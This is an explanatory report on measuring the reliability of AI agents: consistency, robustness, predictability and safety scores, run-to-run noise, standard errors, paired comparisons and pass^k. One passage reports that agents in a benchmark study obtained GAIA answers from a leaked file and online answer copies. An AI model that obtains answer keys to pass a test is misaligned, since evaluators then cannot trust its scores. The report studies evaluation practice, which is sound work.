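# Reliability profiles in AI evaluation reports: what to disclose beyond accuracy

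## What a reliability profile is

An evaluation usually reports an AI system's accuracy, the average share of tasks the system solves in a single attempt. A reliability profile is a set of separate scores, reported alongside accuracy, that describe how the system behaves from one attempt to the next. The scores cover consistency (whether repeated attempts agree), robustness (whether small changes to a task alter the result), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety (how often and how severely it breaks rules while attempting a task).

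Suppose two systems each solve 60% of the same ten tasks, but one solves the same six every time, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A user of the first system soon learns which four tasks to hand to a person, and its developer has four failures to reproduce and fix. With the second, success on a task doesn't predict success on the next attempt, and anyone who submits the same task twice has a 48% chance of getting one success and one failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study that proposed the four-part profile, calls the first kind of system "far more manageable".

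The second system can still be the better choice. If answers are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm, a user can rerun it until it succeeds and eventually complete all ten tasks, while the first system never completes more than six. The choice therefore depends on the job and on whether a system fails the same tasks every time, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company database. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to act in. A run is one complete attempt by a system at one task, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes. Two runs with different trajectories can end in the same correct answer, even if the agent skipped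 an identity check in one of them.

A benchmark score measures the model, its settings and its scaffold together, but the scaffold is easy to overlook because people tend to talk about "the model's score". In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents under a shared testing harness, Claude Opus 4 solved 64.8% of one benchmark in one scaffold, for $666, and 57.6% in another, for $1,686. The first result also used a high reasoning setting, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap.

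| Dimension | Question it answers | Related engineering practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of the same task agree in outcome, actions and cost? | Flight-critical software must execute deterministically |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives changes in wording, data format or tools that should not matter? | Manufacturers test aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures and vibration |
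| Predictability | Does the system's stated confidence indicate whether it succeeded? | Nuclear risk analysts model failure modes and their probabilities |
| Safety | How often does the system break set rules during a task, and how severe are the breaches? | Permitted failure rates fall as the consequences get worse |

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense that excludes deliberate attacks on an agent and the wider question of whether a system's goals match human values.

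### Where the four dimensions come from

Rabanser and colleagues searched reliability practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and industrial process control for concerns that recur under different names. Railway standards require predictable interlocking, the logic that keeps two trains off conflicting routes. A car standard covers cases where every component works as designed but the vehicle is still unsafe because a sensor has met something outside its limits. Chemical plants formally study how a small deviation in a process might spread. The Princeton group drew its four dimensions from this material, then wrote twelve scores to measure them. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they chose the scores before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

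Some of these fields attach numbers to their requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration ranks the ways aircraft systems can fail by their consequences. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a "major" failure condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins, should have an average probability on the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The limit is one in ten million for a "hazardous" condition and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The last limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred catastrophic conditions, each at its limit, would have a combined rate of about one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours, rather than the one per billion that people often quote.

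Process industries use safety integrity levels, which come from the international standard IEC 61508. These grade protective functions such as an emergency shutdown, which sits idle until something calls on it. At the top level, SIL 4, the average probability that the function fails when called on must lie between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, according to the table in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). (Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as below one in 100,000, which is the bottom of that band and ten times stricter than its upper limit.)

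No current agent benchmark could check a figure as small as one in a billion. An evaluator who saw no failures in 130 independent runs could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. Aviation supports its figure by analyzing designs rather than counting crashes. Under the FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, so the argument depends on how several unlikely failures combine in a design, and the agency generally regards numerical analysis alone as insufficient. Evaluators of agents have little design analysis of that sort, so they rely mostly on counting failures.

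The engineering parallel is close for consistency, where both fields repeat a run and compare the results, but weaker for predictability. In a nuclear risk assessment, engineers predict how the plant will fail, whereas the agent scores measure how well the agent predicts its own failures. The closest engineering equivalent is probably the "safe mode", in which a system cuts back its own functions once uncertainty passes a threshold.

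### What engineers mean by reliability

Reliability engineers use an older, stricter definition, in which reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the time until the first failure, reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). For a machine that fails at a constant rate λ, this is e^(−λt). A pump with a constant failure rate of one per 1,000 hours therefore has a probability of e^(−0.008), or 99.2%, of getting through an eight-hour shift without failing.

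That calculation requires an agreed definition of failure, knowledge of the mix of demands the pump will face (its "operational profile", in engineering terms), and conditions that stay within stated bounds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are missing for agents.

Failure, the mix of demands and the operating conditions are all hard to specify for an AI agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, grades an agent mainly on the final state of a shop's or airline's database. The paper points out that an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. People can disagree about whether that run failed. An agent may also meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, so there is no fixed distribution over which to average a failure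 rate. The operating conditions also change as the surrounding software, the data and users' habits drift, and the agent's own behaviour is partly random.

For these reasons, the Princeton group calls its scores a "working operationalization" of reliability, meaning quantities that anyone can compute and compare now, before the formal groundwork is finished. The group does not claim to have redefined the word. It notes that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects, and that formal models of how reliability grows during testing came later.

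Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. They think established reliability engineering methods still work if engineers reinterpret some of the terms. For instance, exposure might be measured in task-hours or tool calls instead of hours of operation. They also hold that evidence can lapse, and that if someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the affected parts need testing again.

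How fully an operational profile can be specified depends on what the reliability claim covers. Nobody can write down the operational profile of a general-purpose model. An airline that uses an agent to handle refunds can get much closer, because it has records of what customers ask for and can decide which errors count as failures. A benchmark falls between the two. Its tasks serve as the mix of demands, its grading rule as the definition of failure, and its scaffold and settings as the operating conditions. A profile measured on a benchmark therefore holds for that benchmark, and applies to a real job only as far as the job resembles it.

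Engineers also use a broader term, dependability, which covers reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. The Princeton profile overlaps heavily with it, as the paper acknowledges. The paper leaves out availability and maintainability because, it argues, uptime and ease of repair depend on the servers and software that host a model rather than on how the agent behaves. The profile's consistency and robustness correspond roughly to reliability in the engineering sense, and its safety dimension corresponds roughly to engineering safety. Integrity has no explicit counterpart, which is a little odd for agents that can write to databases.

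A year earlier, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) had also argued, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, that benchmarks don't measure reliability, but they defined it differently. They call a model reliable on a type of task if it always, or nearly always, answers correctly when the question is clear. They argue that once models score around 90 to 95% on a benchmark, researchers treat it as finished, attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to something harder, so developers have little reason to fix the last few failures.

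To see what those last errors were, Vendrow and colleagues gave several models questions from fifteen older benchmarks, inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, faulty questions accounted for 48% of the models' errors, and the rest were real mistakes. One model of the time, asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, correctly divided to get 737 and then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

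In this usage, reliability means accuracy very close to 100% on easy material. In the Princeton usage, reliability is separate from accuracy, and an agent that fails every task every time counts as perfectly consistent. Both usages are defensible, but a report that calls a system "reliable" needs to make clear which meaning applies.

### The Princeton study

Most of the published figures for full profiles come from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested agents on two benchmarks.

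GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of 466 questions that are simple for people to understand but tedious to answer. One of the easiest is to find the enrolment of a particular clinical trial as listed on a US government website; the answer is 90. Harder ones may need many steps and several tools, such as a browser, a spreadsheet reader and code. Each question has one short correct answer, which makes grading nearly automatic. When the benchmark came out, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The Princeton study uses the 165 questions in the public validation set.

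In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative. It receives a policy document and database tools, and talks with a customer simulated by a second language model. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions but, if only one of these is possible, prefers whichever saves the most money. The agent passes only if its sole change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the two correct savings figures, 54.04 and 41.64. The Princeton study uses the airline half of the benchmark. Other researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of that half's 50 tasks, which left 26 verified tasks.

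The study covers fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-5.2 appears twice, at two reasoning settings. Every model attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions, for a total of 825 runs per model on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench. Further runs used reworded instructions, injected tool failures and altered data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model judge checked for rule violations.

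The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero wherever they could. That removes a large source of variation, so the scores may overstate the reliability of agents that people run at higher temperatures. Reasoning models do not offer the setting and ran at their providers' defaults, so differences in consistency between reasoning models and the others may partly reflect the difference in temperature settings. The researchers also used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and a different scaffold could produce a different profile.

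The final version of the study also fixed a leak of answers to the GAIA benchmark. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live dashboard for the results, describes three ways agents could get the answers: a file they could access contained them, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to copies of the answers online. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common sites that host copies. Figures from the earlier draft, which covered fourteen models, predate these fixes and are not strictly comparable with the final ones.

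In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed fifteen agents, the newest running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It listed Claude Opus 4.8 as awaiting evaluation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which the dashboard does not yet profile.

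## How much a score moves between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, with the same model, scaffold and settings. Its score ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who had edited the prompt between the lowest-scoring run and the highest could have wrongly reported the 3.6-point difference as an improvement.

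### Why identical requests give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and, at ordinary temperatures, picks one partly at random. Runs can differ in practice even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and should therefore produce the same output every time.

One cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model's probabilities depend on a great many such sums. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware divides and orders the arithmetic, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of those probabilities. This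 matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long run contains many near-ties, and the token chosen at each one affects everything the model writes afterwards.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split between two temperature-zero runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both working on a bug in the web framework Django. The runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. In another agent, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

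Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test. The agent that averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature averaged only 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives another, statistical reason to leave the temperature alone. If a model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero makes it either always right or always wrong on each question, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This turns noise that repeated runs could have averaged away into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

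Agents' scores also vary for reasons outside the model. The websites that a GAIA agent consults change, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may word its requests differently each time. Time limits can also affect results. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) submitted models' programs to the LeetCode programming site, where 7.3% of runs failed by exceeding the time limit. They warn that identical code can pass on one submission and fail on the next.

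Machine resources can matter more than any of these. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Under the strictest, the system killed any attempt that even briefly exceeded the task's recommended resources, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With no cap, 0.5% did, and the score was 6 points higher. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended resources changed the score by no more than noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, the agent began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing a full set of data-science packages. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, giving the agent five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

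A machine with more resources shifts the score in the same direction on every run, so repeating the evaluation on that machine will neither reveal the shift nor average it out. Two laboratories using different machines can each report a score that barely varies between runs and still get different scores from each other. The Terminal-Bench team has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

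### Task variance and run variance

When an evaluator runs a system K times on each of T tasks, the score is uncertain for two reasons. Another equally good set of tasks would have been a little easier or harder, and another set of runs on the same tasks would have given different results by chance.

Let p be the system's chance of solving a particular task in one attempt. Write B for the variance of p from task to task, and W for the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt. Averaging K independent attempts at a task divides the luck by K, so the task averages have variance B + W/K. The score is the mean of T such averages, which divides the variance by T:

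Variance of the score = B/T + W/(T × K)

The standard error is the square root of this. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

For example, a system might have a 90% chance of success on 50 of 100 tasks and a 30% chance on the other 50. Its expected score is 60%. Each task's chance of success differs from that mean by 0.3, so B = 0.3² = 0.09. W is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

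| Runs per task | Standard error, for tasks of this kind | Standard error, for these exact 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 0 |

The middle column applies to claims about the system's ability, such as "this agent solves about 60% of jobs like these". It never falls below 3.0 points, because rerunning the same 100 tasks doesn't make them more representative. The right-hand column drops the B term. It applies to questions about these tasks alone, such as whether a colleague who reran the evaluation would get the same score, or whether a new prompt helped on this benchmark. It also applies if the benchmark includes every job the system will ever do.

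A common mistake is to treat five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent attempts. That gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too small for the ability claim (3.5) and too large for the rerun claim (1.7). The safe method for the ability claim is to average each task's runs, then divide the standard deviation of the 100 task averages by the square root of 100. The rerun claim requires W, which takes at least two runs per task to estimate. One run per task gives only the sum of B and W, which for pass-or-fail tasks equals m(1 − m), where m is the mean score.

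Miller justifies the B term by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar tasks. Hardly any benchmark was built that way. Zhou and colleagues, who used the 100 most recent free LeetCode problems, call it an idealization to treat those problems as a random sample, and they report both kinds of error. The middle column is probably best read as a minimum, since it accounts only for chance differences between the benchmark and the real job.

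If the tasks in the Princeton study had the same mix of difficulty as this example, running each task five times would give a standard error of 2.7 points on the 165 GAIA tasks and 6.8 points on the 26 τ-bench tasks.

The two-term formula also leaves out variation from prompts and judges. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

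### Ten runs of six agents

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most direct measurements of run noise in agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check each fix. They combined three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned for coding; and the much larger Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, making six agents. They ran each agent on all 500 tasks ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, which produced 60,000 trajectories across twelve configurations.

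The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of the run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It was never lower at temperature zero and was sometimes higher, though the increases are probably not meaningful, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

The researchers then calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² runs. The 2.8 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

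| True improvement | Runs per agent if σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They recommend estimating accuracy from several runs, using a calculation like this to choose how many, and reporting pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) beside the average.

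These run counts apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, because σ here excludes task variance. An agent that wins after 36 runs has shown that it is better on SWE-bench Verified, but its one-point lead could still reverse on 500 new issues. For this reason, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticizes reporting only the spread between runs. The three models are also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so their σ values may not apply to those systems.

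### What repetition can buy

Zhou and colleagues asked how far repeating a test can reduce the uncertainty in its score. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 LeetCode problems with each of two prompts, for 15,840 graded runs. The models wrote each program in one go, without tools, mostly at a temperature of 0.3.

Their "variance ceiling" is the variance of a score from one run divided by the variance of a score averaged over infinitely many runs. It equals 1 + W/B in the notation above. In the 100-task example, it is 1 + 0.15/0.09, or about 2.7, so adding runs can reduce the standard error by at most 39%, from 4.9 points to 3.0.

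On the LeetCode problems the ceiling was much lower, with a median of 1.34 and a range of 1.05 to 1.71 after the researchers excluded two models with inconsistent settings. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The gain is small because results rarely changed between runs. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five.

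In the same study, pooling the runs as if they were all independent gave intervals that were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task to estimate B and W, then spending most of the remaining budget on new tasks. The best number of runs per task depends on how much a new task costs compared with a model attempt. In their data, repeated runs become worthwhile once writing and checking a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one attempt, and five runs are ideal when it costs about 73 to 88 times as much.

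They limit the result to one benchmark at one low temperature, and agents may well have more to gain. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures allow a check. A spread of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks implies a W of about 0.11. For DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate scaffold, which averaged 34.4%, W is half the total variance, so the ceiling is about 2.0. For Devstral-2 in the simpler scaffold, the ceiling is about 1.35, close to the LeetCode median. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the ceiling varies a good deal between agents, even on the same benchmark.

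### Agent noise and judge noise

When a language model grades the runs, part of the variation in a score comes from the grader. An evaluator can measure this by grading the same saved trajectories several times and comparing the spread in scores with the spread across complete new runs.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores varied on a benchmark of 258 tasks in which an agent has to act on images sent by a simulated user. Across three complete runs, the standard deviation of the score was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Across three gradings of the same trajectories, it was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6.

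A complete run includes a fresh grading, so its true spread can't be smaller than the judge's alone. Kimi's measured spread is smaller for complete runs than for the judge alone, which shows how imprecise estimates from three repeats are. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) gives the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from R runs as about 1/√(2(R − 1)), which is 50% for three runs and 27% for eight. The MM-ToolSandBox figures support the conclusion that the judge contributes noticeably to a total spread of about one point, but they are too imprecise to show how much.

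Changing the judge had a much larger effect than rerunning it. When Ma and colleagues replaced their usual judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with Qwen 3.5-397B, every agent's score rose by between 3 and 12 points. The order of the agents stayed nearly the same, but Qwen 3.5-27B, which had scored 34.9% to GPT-5.4's 41.5%, now tied with it at about 47%. The Qwen judge scored models from its own family more leniently. As with machine resources, repeated runs under a single judge would not have revealed this.

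### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Most readers of an evaluation want to know which of two systems is better. If both attempted the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract one system's result from the other's on each task, then calculate the standard error of those differences. Tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting cancels this shared difficulty. In Miller's notation, pairing the results this way reduces the variance of the estimated gap by 2 × Cov/T, where Cov is the covariance between the two systems' chances of success across tasks and T is the number of tasks. The method requires only that the evaluator keep the task-level results.

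Suppose an evaluator compares the earlier system, which has a 90% chance of success on half of its 100 tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, with a rival whose chance is 5 points lower on every task. With one run each, the standard error of the gap is 7.0 points if the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated and 5.5 if the evaluator pairs them by task. With five runs each, the standard errors fall to 4.9 and 2.5, so the evaluator can just about detect the 5-point difference by pairing the scores. Because the gap is the same on every task, the only error left after pairing is random variation between runs, which more runs would keep reducing.

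Pairing doesn't remove all task variance, because real systems differ more on some tasks than on others. Still, Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeds task noise once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator uses unpaired scores from one run. Either pairing or averaging over many runs alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

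This largely reconciles the Zhou and Bjarnason results. Repeating runs adds little precision to a single score, because differences between tasks cause most of its uncertainty. It helps much more when comparing two similar systems, because pairing has already removed most of those differences. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same model, and one seemed to be pulling ahead on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

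Miller puts tasks and runs into one planning formula. To detect a true gap of δ with the same error rates as before, the number of tasks must be at least

T = 7.85 × (D + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂)/δ²

where D is the variance across tasks of the gap between the two systems' chances of success, W₁ and W₂ are their within-task variances, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs. With plausible values and 198 tasks, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 969 tasks even with no run noise at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to three or more systems.

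Pairing doesn't protect a comparison from choices that affect both systems. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-agent system for answering questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler one, using the same 100 questions and three runs. On a scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system scored 0.226 higher for completeness (95% interval 0.115 to 0.344) but only 0.060 higher for correctness (−0.080 to 0.200). The difference in correctness changed to −0.010 when the judge saw the answers without the system's working, and to −0.118 when a different model wrote the answers.

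### Related tasks and small benchmarks

All these formulas assume that tasks are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage can get most of them wrong. A clustered standard error corrects for this by including the correlation between results from the same group. If results within a group always agree, each group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the clustered standard error equals the ordinary one. On the reading benchmark DROP, which has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, it was nearly twice as large. An evaluator who draws ten tasks from one code repository or customer database has the same problem.

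The usual 95% interval is less reliable on small benchmarks. It is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 tasks, the interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

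The failure is easiest to see at extreme scores. If an agent solves all 26 verified τ-bench tasks, the standard formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, as if there were no doubt. The Wilson interval, an old alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 87% to 100%. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that every true score is equally likely and update that assumption with the results. For the 26 tasks, this gives almost the same interval. In their simulations of clustered tasks and of paired comparisons, only Bayesian methods designed for that structure performed well with few tasks. Miller recommends the normal approximation, but the disagreement is mostly about the number of tasks. The methods agree when there are thousands, but many agent benchmarks have fewer than a few hundred.

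Confidence intervals based on few runs also need a correction. An evaluator who estimates run noise from three scores should multiply the standard error by 4.30, from the t-distribution, instead of 1.96, because three scores give a poor estimate of the spread. Roig, who works for an AI vendor, used this correction in tests of 35 model configurations. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 75.8% over three runs, with an interval of 72.5% to 79.2%. The normal formula would have given about 74.3% to 77.3%.

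### Whether run noise changes rankings

Some evidence suggests that variation between runs matters little when choosing a system. In Roig's tests, the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.13 points, while the models' scores ranged from 10.5% to 88.8%. Ma and colleagues report that neither agent noise nor judge noise changed the rankings in their repeated runs. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Fixing them raised some scores by up to 12 points, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

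The objection is right that one run is often enough to compare systems whose scores are far apart. But a rank correlation over a whole leaderboard depends mostly on such pairs. Ma and colleagues repeated full runs for only two models, which had tied at 41.5%. The next model above them scored nearly 7 points higher and the next below about 5 points lower, so a spread of around one point was unlikely to change their places relative to the other models.

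People usually choose between neighbours on a leaderboard, or between two versions of the same agent. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings*, a forum post that reanalyses the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 data, found that 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs were statistically indistinguishable, compared with only 23% of all 325 possible pairs. The post calls these pairs "equivalent", but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Agents were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, and the post attributes the lack of detectable differences to the benchmark having only 89 tasks.

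Run noise alone is often too small to reorder a leaderboard, but run noise and task noise together make the order of most neighbouring entries meaningless. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks unless the configurations are documented and match. That threshold seems reasonable for benchmarks with several hundred tasks but rather lenient for those with a hundred.

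### What a report must state

To judge a difference between two scores, a reader needs at least:

- the number of tasks, any grouping among them, and the number of runs per task;
- a standard error or interval, with a statement of whether it covers new tasks or only reruns of the same ones, and how the evaluator calculated it;
- for a comparison, the average task-by-task difference with its own interval, or the task-level results from which a reader can calculate it;
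- the conditions that shift every run together, namely the model version, temperature, scaffold, time and resource limits, dates, and any models that acted as judge or simulated user, and whether they were the same for both systems.

If a report gives only scores and the number of tasks, readers can use Wang's approximation for the standard error of the gap between two systems' scores. When both systems attempted the same T tasks once, the standard error is usually close to √(s(1 − s)/T), where s is either system's score. Readers should take the gap seriously only if it is at least about twice the standard error.

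In *ORAgentBench*, for example, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen agents on 107 planning and scheduling tasks, giving thirteen of the agents a single run. Kimi K2.6 passed 27.1% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.2%, a difference of one task. By Wang's rule, telling two agents apart at that level takes a gap of about 8.4 points, or nine tasks.

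## Consistency: whether repeated runs agree

A system's overall score can hold almost steady while its results on individual tasks change. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) tested several web agents three times each on 187 tasks in a simulated online shop. A plain agent using GPT-5.4-mini had an average success rate of 38.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points between runs. Yet it completed 35 of the tasks (19%) in some runs and failed them in others.

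Consistency scores measure this instability separately for each task. They compare repeated runs by whether the agent succeeds, what actions it takes, and how much time and money it uses.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. Researchers who study code generation use pass@k because automated tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and every attempt needs to go well.

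The two agents from the earlier example each solve 60% of the same ten tasks. The steady agent solves the same six every time, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Runs (k) | Steady agent, both measures | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

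To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. For one task, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages each estimate over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, for example, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in three of those pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9.

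Squaring the observed success rate instead of counting gives 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. On average, this shortcut overstates pass^k, and the matching shortcut for pass@k understates it. The counting formulas are unbiased, but they are imprecise when k equals n, because each task then contributes only a 0 or a 1.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was about 25%. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have had a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time. Some of the drop may come from the simulated customer, whose messages vary between runs, rather than from the agent.

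pass^k can be low because an agent is inconsistent or because it is simply bad at the tasks. An agent that solves the same one task in ten every time has a pass^5 of 10%, barely above the erratic agent's 8%.

### Outcome consistency

To score agreement alone, Rabanser and colleagues take each task's observed success rate p̂, calculate (2p̂ − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, a task with one or four successes scores 0.36, and a task with two or three successes scores 0.04.

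The formula is the same as 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂). The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which can't exceed 1/4, so the score is one minus the ratio of the observed variance to the maximum variance.

The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent's real chance of success is 60%, so its true score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

A score is easier to interpret when converted into the chance that two runs of the same task end the same way. That chance is p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + (2p − 1)²)/2, so an agent with a true score of S gives matching results with probability (1 + S)/2. For the erratic agent, which scores 0.04, this probability is 52%, only slightly above the 50% expected from coin tosses.

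### Why the number of runs changes the score

An evaluator never sees the true success rate p, only the observed rate p̂ from K runs. This pushes the score up. On average 2p̂ − 1 equals 2p − 1, but it varies around that value with a variance of 4p(1 − p)/K. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

Expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

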